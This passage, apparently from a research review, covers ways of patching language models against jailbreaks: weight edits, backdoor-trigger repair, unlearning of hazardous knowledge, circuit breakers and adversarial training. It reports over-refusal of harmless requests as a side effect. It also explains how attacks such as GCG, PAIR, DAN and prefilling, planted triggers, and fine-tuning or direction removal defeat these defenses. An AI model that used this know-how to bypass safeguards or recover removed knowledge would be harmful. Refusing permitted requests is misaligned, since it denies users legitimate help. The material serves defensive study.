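The edit also lowered MT-Bench scores by between 0.34 and 0.58 points in four of the five models. Some other defenses did much more damage. For example, one that fine-tunes selected layers reduced Vicuna's score from 6.77 to 3.70. After the edit, most scores on seven narrower tasks, such as summarizing and answering questions about a passage, changed little, but Mistral's summarization score fell by about a fifth.

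### How narrow is the change?

Wang and colleagues describe both methods as precise, and they are in the sense that they change only a few matrices. But the number of edited weights doesn't determine how many requests the edit affects.

The keys give some reason for doubt. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, put the same subjects into different sentences and recorded the activations that methods like MEMIT use as keys. In Llama-3-8B, the activations for a given subject were very similar whatever the rest of the sentence was about. If harmful words behave the same way, "bomb" has nearly the same key in a request for bomb-making instructions as in a question about the Second World War, so an edit aimed at the request would change the model's processing of "bomb" almost as much in the question.

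The new value therefore has to make later layers produce a refusal when the rest of the text is harmful, and leave the answer unchanged when the rest is harmless. The drift penalty trains it to do the latter, but in DELMAN only on questions of the form "What is a bomb?", which doesn't cover a question about how the army disposes of old bombs. General tests of ability can miss this kind of damage, as PatchBench showed for steering, so refusals of harmless questions containing the edited words could have risen a good deal without affecting the scores.

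The edits also appear to reach well beyond their targets. Wang and colleagues edited Llama-2 using requests from a single category of harm and then tested it on five others. An edit based only on chemical and biological weapons also stopped many attacks that sought misinformation or other harmful content. They found that the keys of harmful words from different categories overlap heavily, which would explain this. The overlap helps a patch stop variants, but it also means that DELMAN, like the steering setups in PatchBench, makes the model more cautious in general.

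The margin for error is small with images. The table shows how InternVL3.5-8B, another model that accepts images, performed when Wang and colleagues edited the keys of more than one image token. The ability score is from MM-Vet-v2, a general test of image understanding.

| Image tokens edited | Attack success rate | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69.1 |
| One | 3% | 69.3 |
| Two | 1% | 45.4 |
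| Three | 0% | 19.7 |

Editing the wrong token is just as damaging. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing the token that received the most attention lowered the ability score from 56.9 to 55.5, while editing a random one lowered it to 10.4. Both edits reduced the attack success rate to zero, so a developer who measured only that rate couldn't have told them apart.

### One edit after another

Edits would accumulate as users report new holes, and overlapping keys can make them interfere with each other.

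In the two-number example, the first edit accidentally changed the value of (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Suppose the developer uses ROME again to restore the old value. This works, but it undoes about a third of the first edit, so (1, 0) now returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1). It also changes the value of (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, to (0.48, 0.52). Solving for both edits together would preserve them both, but would move the value of (0, 1) even further, to (0.75, 0.25). Real keys have thousands of numbers, so far more edits can be made without overlapping. Edits will still overlap eventually, especially if harmful words have similar keys.

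Wang and colleagues made four successive edits to Llama-2, each for a different category of harm, and attacked the model with GCG after each one. The overall attack success rate fell every time, and it never rose again for a category they had already edited. This is encouraging, but four edits is very few, and after each one they measured only attack success, not ability or over-refusal. They say the model could drift over a longer series. The EVA paper presents rapid successive updates as one of its method's advantages, but its main experiments don't test them.

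Experience with editing facts is a reason for caution. Sun and colleagues describe a known problem called model collapse, in which a model's general abilities degrade severely as successive edits accumulate. AlphaEdit, a later variant of MEMIT, tries to prevent it by removing the part of each update that would change the values of ordinary keys. (AlphaSteer protects harmless activations in much the same way.)

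That protection may also remove most of the benefit for refusal. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adapted AlphaEdit to make Llama-2-7B refuse jailbreaks, but the share of jailbreaks the model refused rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. This test isn't conclusive, because the researchers edited a single layer and had a competing method of their own. Still, a developer may have to choose between edits that change refusals and edits that are safe to repeat.

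### Building the refusal direction into the weights

Other edits don't look for harmful words at all. They start from the refusal direction and make the model's own matrices push activations along it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, propose the simplest version, called ROSI. Arditi and colleagues had removed the refusal direction from the weights, and ROSI strengthens it instead. It changes every matrix W whose output the model adds to its activations:

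W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1 and computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The number α sets the strength, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input h, the edited matrix gives

W′h = Wh + α(w̄ · h)ŝ

Because w̄ is the average of the rows of W, w̄ · h is the average of the numbers in the original output Wh. The formula includes no test for whether a request is harmful, so ROSI is closer to always-on steering than to CAST.

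The table shows results for five of the nine models Abu Shairah and colleagues tested. DAN is the persona prompt described earlier, and WildJailbreak is a large collection of jailbreaks modeled on tactics real users have tried. The last column is based on 512 everyday instructions.

| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | DAN success | WildJailbreak success | Everyday requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
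| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 52.0% → 15.3% | 89.4% → 44.6% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 36.0% → 7.0% | 91.8% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 40.3% → 11.7% | 90.7% → 36.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% → 100% | 32.3% → 5.0% | 81.2% → 43.9% | 100% → 99.4% |

All five edited models look almost perfect on plain requests, but four of them still fail about 37% to 59% of the time on the more realistic jailbreaks. These are big improvements for so little effort, but a developer who tested only plain requests would greatly overestimate how well the patch works.

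Side effects were minor except in the smallest models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the nine models. However, few everyday instructions resemble harmful requests.

ROSI can also restore some refusal to models deliberately fine-tuned to drop it. These models have little refusal signal to measure, so Abu Shairah and colleagues first instructed them in writing to refuse harmful requests. They computed the direction from the resulting activations, edited the weights and then deleted the instruction. In an 8-billion-weight model from the uncensored Dolphin series, refusals of plain harmful requests rose from 65.8% to 100%, but the DAN jailbreak still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

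### Editing only the parts that matter

Steer2Edit is more selective. Sun and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component with its own small matrix W, and give it the update

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

The vector v̂ is a refusal vector for that component of the layer, scaled to length 1. The vector k̂ is Wᵀv̂, also scaled to length 1, and it makes the edit depend on the input. For an input h, the edit adds λ(k̂ · h)v̂ to the component's output, and k̂ · h is proportional to how far the original output extended along v̂. The edit therefore strengthens a head's push toward refusal on requests where the head already pushed that way, and adds no push on requests where it didn't.

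The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between the component's average output and the refusal vector:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α limit the total size of the edit and the number of components it affects. If ρ is 0.2 and α is 0.8, the threshold ρα is 0.16. A head with g = 0.20 gets λ = 1, and a head with g = 0.10 is unchanged. A head with g = −0.18 usually pushes the model away from refusal, and it gets λ = −0.5, which weakens that push.

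The edit must leave most components alone. When Sun and colleagues removed the threshold and edited every component, Llama-2-7B refused almost none of the jailbreaks and its average ability score fell to 6.3%. The results were much better with the threshold. In the table, the share of jailbreaks refused is an average over GCG and a stronger attack that trains a language model to write suffixes. Ability is the average score on commonsense, coding and math questions.

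| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses almost none of its ability score, but the larger Llama model loses nearly a third, and its math score falls from 48.3% to 26.9%. Ordinary steering at a moderate strength made the same Llama model refuse only 78.9% of the jailbreaks but kept its ability at 48.1%. Part of the loss comes from the researchers choosing the settings by refusals, and a developer could pick a weaker edit.

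Sun and colleagues also tested over-refusal on about 1,000 harmless prompts that cautious models often refuse by mistake. Llama-2-7B refused 60.1% of them before the edit and 66.4% after it. When steering raised this rate by a similar amount, to 65.8%, the model refused only 60.5% of the jailbreaks, far fewer than with the edit. This is fairly good evidence that an edit can be more selective than adding one vector to every request. But they didn't compare the edit with CAST, AdaSteer or AlphaSteer, which are also more selective than that.

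The ability scores from Sun and colleagues also give reason to doubt one of EVA's. Sun and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-2-7B solved 24.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Wang and colleagues report 97.7% for the same model on the same set, and 97.4% after their edit. Such a high score for an old, small model suggests that Wang and colleagues measured something easier than solving the problems, so the 0.3-point drop is weak evidence that the model kept its math ability.

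The two methods also change different parts of the model. Steer2Edit's changes for refusal are concentrated in a few attention heads, mostly in later layers, with almost none in the feed-forward networks. EVA changes only feed-forward networks, in early layers, and also works on Llama-2-7B. A successful edit therefore shows that changing one part of the model is enough to affect refusal, not that refusal happens only there.

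### Finding the cause before making the repair

An edit can also fail because it targets the wrong thing, such as the topic of jaguar hunting when a secret phrase like "Current year: 2026" triggers the behavior. Gao and colleagues designed Patcher to identify which part of the reported prompt caused the failure before changing any weights.

It starts from the reported prompt and the harmful answer, and computes

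L = −log P(answer | prompt)

Patcher then calculates the gradient of L for each token in the prompt, which measures how much a small change to the numbers representing that token would change the probability of the answer. The length of the gradient is the token's score. A clustering algorithm splits the scores into a high and a low group, and Patcher treats the tokens in the high group as the trigger. If the tokens of "Current year: 2026" scored above 0.8 and those about jaguars scored below 0.3, the algorithm would separate them without being given a cutoff or the phrase's length.

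In tests with five kinds of poisoning, 81% to 91% of the tokens Patcher picked belonged to the trigger, and it missed few of the trigger's tokens. Some mistakes are tolerable because of how the repair works. Patcher inserts the suspected phrase at random positions in 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse those requests with and without the phrase. Two penalties, like the one in DELMAN, limit how far the model drifts on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the phrase. The repair is therefore a short fine-tuning run instead of a computed edit.

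Gao and colleagues compared Patcher with other repairs on Llama-3.1-8B, using all five kinds of poisoning and four everyday tasks, such as classifying news stories.

| Repair | Success rate of attacks with the secret phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 91–99% |
| ROME | 91–97% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78–99% |
| Patcher | 0–5% |

Patcher lowered accuracy on the everyday tasks by one to five percentage points. ROME hardly reduced the attacks, which supports Gao and colleagues' doubts about such local changes. DELMAN's results suggest that edits with many keys can do better, though nobody has shown that they work against planted triggers.

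Patcher has an advantage over most patches because it looks for one fixed phrase that an attacker has put in the model. Gao and colleagues report that Patcher also helps when the developer doesn't know whether a reported failure came from a trigger. But when PAIR has reworded a whole request, the cause may be spread over every sentence, leaving no small group of tokens to find. In that case, the developer has to train the model on examples of the failure itself.

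## Does unlearning remove dangerous knowledge or only hide it?

Steering and weight edits can make a model refuse more often, but they leave its knowledge in place. If a new jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can still explain how to make a virus more contagious. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge. If it works, one patch could close every hole that leads to that knowledge, including those nobody has found yet.

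Unlearning meets the strictest standard only if nobody can tell the resulting model from one trained without the dangerous material. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call this true forgetting in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. A weaker result is behavioral suppression, in which the model only stops giving the answers to ordinary prompts. Between the two, traces of the knowledge in the model's activations become fainter but don't disappear. Shankar and colleagues argue that suppression can be enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, but that dangerous knowledge requires true forgetting. None of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

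### Three ways to unlearn

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains text on the dangerous subject, such as papers on enhancing pathogens, and the retain set contains text on things the model should still know.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make each text in the forget set less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. It is usually combined with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. The adjustments don't weaken as the text becomes less probable, so too much gradient ascent can ruin the model's language in general.

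Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a text in the forget set, divided by the probability the original model gave it. In a simple version, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step for that text by

w = 2r / (1 + r)

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the text is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, w is 0.18. At a hundredth, w is 0.02, and further training on that text barely changes the model.

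Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations instead of the output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It trains the model to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

L(forget) = the average of |h − c·u|² over the tokens of hazardous text

L(retain) = the average of |h − h₀|² over the tokens of ordinary text

- h is the model's current activation at a token, in one chosen layer.
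- h₀ is the original model's activation at the same token.
- u is a random vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
- c sets how far to push, and α sets how much the ordinary text counts.

Suppose c·u is (6, 8), and a sentence about anthrax produces the activation (3, 1). The squared distance between them is 3² + 7², or 58. Training reduces it by moving the activation toward (6, 8), which is about three times as long as the original and has nothing to do with anthrax. Later layers can't use the result. If α is 100, moving an activation from ordinary text by one unit adds 100 to the loss, more than the 58 that training could remove by reaching (6, 8). The weights therefore have to change in a way that affects hazardous text and little else.

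RMU takes little compute because it changes the weights of only three layers. Li, Pan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with unrelated articles, since training on closely related text could partly reteach the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

### Testing for dangerous knowledge in public

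Li, Pan and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They didn't test the dangerous knowledge directly because a public exam on building bioweapons, for example, would need a dangerous answer key. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

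To check that the public questions work as a substitute for more dangerous ones, the researchers held back 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score on the public questions therefore probably means the model lacks the more dangerous knowledge too. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

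The table shows what RMU did to three open-weight models. Random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

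Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. One left the biology score at 59.5% and still reduced the conversation score to 1.00. Li, Pan and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Li, Pan and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. In a very small test of an early version of the method, with one prompt per subject, suffixes optimized with GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. They concluded that the method didn't merely mask the knowledge.

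### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) overturned that conclusion in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They also made two more versions of Zephyr, one unlearned with NPO and one trained in the ordinary way to refuse questions on the same subjects.

The main attacks in their study could hardly have taught the model any hazardous biology. Some didn't change the weights. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the model on only ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the knowledge in the test. So if the score rises after one of these attacks, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original Zephyr scored 64.4%.

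| Protection | No attack | Ten harmless examples | Directions removed from the activations | Optimized text before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

Ten examples restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to refusal training, and 66% of that lost to NPO. RMU was therefore easier to undo than the refusal training it was meant to improve on. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

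RMU's results make sense because it adds something like noise to the activations when the model detects a hazardous subject, and the noise always points in much the same direction. Removing that direction restores the knowledge, just as removing the refusal direction restores harmful answers. The noise also helps explain why GCG failed in the earlier test. Łucki and colleagues, whose modified version of GCG worked, point out that the noise disrupts the standard version, so the attack can fail even when the knowledge is still there.

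The last column most undermines unlearning's original promise, because it shows that a jailbreak can still extract the knowledge through the prompt alone. The researchers needed the weights to find the jailbreak text, so a customer of a closed model couldn't simply repeat the attack. They also scored the models by which of the four answer letters was most probable. When the attacked RMU model answered in full sentences, it was often wrong and overconfident, so an attacker might get less practical help than the scores suggest.

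### Do the other facts come back?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more general test. They took a set of facts that don't depend on each other, such as the years of various 20th-century events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest.

Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did. If the unlearning really erased the facts, the score on the held-out ones should therefore stay low. As *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an online post about the work, explains, the fine-tuning should only make the model try to answer. The measure is the recovery rate:

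recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts) / (original model's accuracy on them)

with both models fine-tuned on the same other facts first. If the unlearned model scores 54% and the original scores 60%, the recovery rate is 90%. Even a model that had lost everything would get 25% by guessing among four options, which is a recovery rate of 42% in this example, so a good result is well above zero.

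For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rates were above 88% on the years of events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger also tried unlearning more aggressively, to test whether the methods had failed because they limited damage to the model's other knowledge. The facts could still be recovered even when the unlearning had seriously damaged that other knowledge.

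The exception was a fourth set of facts, random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. These also seemed to come back at first, but a reviewer's comment led the researchers to a bug in which some names appeared twice with different birthdays. The same post reports that the birthdays no longer came back after they fixed it. The results for knowledge from pre-training didn't change.

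Many other tests use invented facts that the model learned shortly before unlearning, so a method could pass them and still fail to remove knowledge of anthrax, which may appear in thousands of training documents. However, a developer who discovers that a recent fine-tuning run taught the model something dangerous may have a better chance of removing it than these tests of older knowledge suggest.

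### Changing what relearning doesn't restore

Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after a little further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why it happens so fast and a method for resisting it.

They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and split the variation in them into components, each along one direction. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed a much smaller share of the changes to the minor components.

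Under a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning restores is roughly

1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.01, a dominant component has a variance of 100 and a minor one has a variance of 1. After five steps, relearning has restored 99% of the change to the dominant component but only 5% of the change to the minor one. The minor component would need 500 steps to catch up.

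If this formula were the only obstacle, an attacker who trained the model for long enough would still recover the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components mostly carry details specific to individual texts. Training on other texts changes these details in inconsistent directions, so the changes largely cancel out. This second argument is more promising, but it only applies when the attacker trains on facts other than the ones they want to recover.

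The method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the largest components from each activation before computing the unlearning loss. The loss then mostly pushes on what remains. MCU isn't a complete unlearning method, so the researchers combined it with others:

- MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward networks so that their outputs on hazardous text no longer point the way they originally did.
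- CIR removes widely shared directions from each update to the weights.
- SAM, an alternative to MCU, looks for weights at which small further changes don't undo the unlearning.

The table shows scores after unlearning and then after relearning, using Deeb and Roger's design. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity, 64.0% in biology and 65.1% on MMLU. The last column gives the MMLU scores after unlearning cybersecurity and biology, in that order.

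| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8%, 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 49.3%, 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0%, 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3%, 64.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7%, 64.5% |

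The methods in the last three rows improve greatly on RMU and barely reduce general knowledge. But MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding it to RMU made almost no difference, and MLP Breaking and CIR achieved most of the gain without it. SAM also did better than MCU in cybersecurity, although Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited.

The small differences between methods may not mean much. The forget sets came from 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, and the researchers held out a fifth of each for testing, or about 41 and 29 questions. In biology, MCU's 3.3-point advantage over MLP Breaking with CIR alone amounts to about one question. The researchers also chose how many components to remove based partly on the scores after relearning, though most other choices gave similar results.

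MCU did best in a harsher test, in which the attacker also had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. The cybersecurity score rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU, compared with a rise from 19.1% to 35.8% without it. This test is a good way to look for hidden knowledge, but it isn't a realistic attack, since anyone with the original model could use that instead. Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Given what happened to RMU, their method needs such a test before anyone relies on it.

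These methods still take far less compute than retraining. In a comparison at equal levels of forgetting, MLP Breaking with CIR took 96 update steps for cybersecurity and 154 for biology. Adding MCU raised these counts to 208 and 231. Each step drew on a forget set of a few hundred short sentences, plus some ordinary text.

### Copying the model without the knowledge

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes an approach that requires much more computation. The researchers first trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. That is the best target an unlearning method could have, yet a little fine-tuning still brought the old ability back. A model can therefore learn to behave as if it lacked an ability while keeping the weights that produce it.

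The researchers then took a new model with random weights and trained it on the outputs of an unlearned model, a method called distillation. The new model learned the unlearned model's behavior but not its hidden ability, because the outputs contained no trace of that ability and the new weights had never held it.

Starting from random weights is close to retraining the model, so the researchers also tried a compromise. They damaged the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then repaired them by distillation. More noise destroys more of the hidden ability but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60% to 80% as much computing.

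For a model that cost $200 million to train, the method would cost $120 million to $160 million, which is too expensive to count as a patch. The figures come from small models and artificial language and arithmetic tasks, although the method helped on WMDP too. Weaker settings cost less but give less protection. So far, the choice is between cheaper methods that may only hide knowledge and a more reliable one that costs most of what a new training run would.

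### What else the model loses

Dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge, so removing one tends to damage the other. RMU preserved the models' scores in college biology and college computer science, but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what it removed. Using Wikipedia as the retain set probably made the damage worse, because nothing in the training showed which parts of virology to keep. These losses lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly because it averages 57 subjects.

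RMU can also spoil answers to harmless questions. An RMU model often produces gibberish when it detects a hazardous subject, and a question about how the anthrax vaccine works may be close enough to trigger this. Huu-Tien and colleagues found in 2025 that a single word from the forget set could make unlearned models misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. The word works like a poisoned model's secret phrase, except that a user can easily include it by accident.

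Unlearning can damage knowledge with no obvious connection to the forget set. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for pairs of entities, such as people, brands and medical terms, that produce similar activations in a model even if their meanings are unrelated. They then unlearned one entity in each pair and tested the model on the other, using a language model to grade the answers from 0 to 1.

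Gradient ascent lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the entities it was asked to remove from 0.81 to 0.52. The score on medical terms that nobody had asked to remove fell slightly more, from 0.83 to 0.51, while the score on unrelated entities fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. A provider who checked only the requested entities and a sample of unrelated ones would have missed most of the unintended damage.

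The researchers chose these pairs to show that someone could sabotage a model through removal requests that look legitimate. Averaged over all the tests, the score on the entities nobody had named fell by 0.33 with the chosen requests and by 0.05 with random requests of the same size. The researchers tested gradient ascent and NPO on ordinary facts, so the results may not apply to RMU or to knowledge about weapons.

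Li, Zhu and colleagues also propose a repair. Before unlearning, the provider looks for protected entities whose activations overlap with those of the entities to be forgotten. After unlearning, the provider trains the model again to restore the protected entities and push the activations of the entities to be forgotten away from them. In the test on general facts, this raised Llama's score on the damaged entities from 0.50 to 0.80, close to the original 0.84. But it also raised the score on the entities the model was supposed to forget from 0.38 to 0.59, undoing nearly half of the unlearning.

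A company with a closed model can avoid some of these losses by keeping two versions. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company then has to verify who those users are, and anyone who steals or borrows an approved account can use the original model.

### Leaving the material out from the start

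A model can't quickly recover knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing texts related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect with ten harmless examples. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce unrelated abilities and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

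The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, a weakness that unlearning shares. An attacker could supply a paper, or let the model search for one, and ask for help with it. Filtering is therefore most useful when the information is hard to find.

Filtering training data also seems to work less well for skills than for facts. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%. The filtered model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

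This is probably because hacking depends mostly on understanding code, which a company can't leave out of a model it sells to programmers. Unlearning has the same problem. WMDP's cybersecurity questions mainly test what a model knows about tools and techniques, so a model that fails them all might still find a flaw in a program by reading it carefully.

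## Does a short, targeted training run work better?

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A training run with a narrower goal leaves that knowledge in place and teaches the model to handle jailbreaks better. This takes minutes or hours, and unlike a computed edit, it can adjust many layers together.

Further training doesn't always work better than fixes that avoid retraining. When Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the ordinary way, jailbreaks succeeded more than four times as often as with their steering method. The more promising training methods target the model's activations as well as its answers.

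### Breaking off harmful answers

There are endless ways to ask for a bomb recipe, but a model probably has to compute much the same things to write one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore trained models so that these computations stop working, whatever prompt started them. Like RMU, the method uses one collection of harmful text and one of ordinary text. It reduces the loss

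L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ · |h − h₀|

The first term applies to the harmful text and the second to the ordinary text. At each token, h is the model's current activation and h₀ is the original model's.

Suppose a line from a bomb recipe originally produced the activation (3, 4). If the model now produces (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the first term is still large. At (4, −3), the activation is at right angles to the original, so the term is zero and training stops pushing the activation away. The second term penalizes changes to the activations for ordinary text. If one moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), this term is 0.5. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text term and ends with equal weight on both.

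A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely reaches the activations that this training is meant to change. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the requests and training on the harmful answers alone. They also put some refusals into the ordinary text so that the model would keep refusing. Training an adapter for 150 steps, with 16 texts per step, took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

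The table shows the results as first reported. The average covers ten tests, including one without any attack. The refused harmless requests came from 500 real conversations with GPT-4.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Prefilled answers | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
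| Conversation score, out of 10 | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

The result for prefilled answers stood out in 2024 because prefilling defeats ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers can still work against it, since harmful text triggers them wherever it appears. The side effects in the table look small, but Llama-3-8B refused almost three times as many harmless requests as before.

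The robustness figures were too optimistic. Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* by optimizing the numbers that represent the input tokens.

How far the protection spreads depends on the training text. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in categories close to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime did.

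### Training against disturbed activations

A jailbreak affects the answer only by changing the model's activations. Instead of collecting jailbreaks, a developer can change the activations directly and train the model to refuse anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and find the disturbance δ, no longer than a set limit, that makes a harmful answer most likely when added to the activations.
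2. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model refuses in spite of it.

They disturb the activations at four layers spread through the model, and only at the tokens of the prompt. The limit on the size of the disturbance, δ, matters because a jailbreak that moves the activations further than any disturbance in training may still work.

In Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with ordinary refusal training and similar disturbances to the input. The success rate of prefilled-answer attacks fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone reduced these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They could still jailbreak the model by hand, with some effort.

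The method needs nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, but every run finished within 12 hours on one graphics processor. An older method that generates new GCG suffixes throughout training needed over 700 times as many passes through the model. Latent adversarial training also helped remove planted triggers even when the secret phrase was unknown, whereas Patcher has to find the phrase first.

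### Treating a jailbreak like the plain request

Many jailbroken models already behave correctly when they get the same request without the jailbreak. Consistency training trains a model to repeat its own behavior on the plain request when that request is wrapped in a jailbreak.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared two versions of consistency training. The output version, BCT, trains the model to give the wrapped request the same answer it gave to the plain one. Other researchers had developed BCT to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The activation version, ACT, was new. It trains the model to have the same activations on both prompts, without training on its answers.

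The first test was whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. Copying a small model's activations from a plain question into its run on the same question with a misleading hint raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. A deployed model can't do this because nobody supplies the plain version of each prompt, so ACT trains the model to produce those activations by itself.

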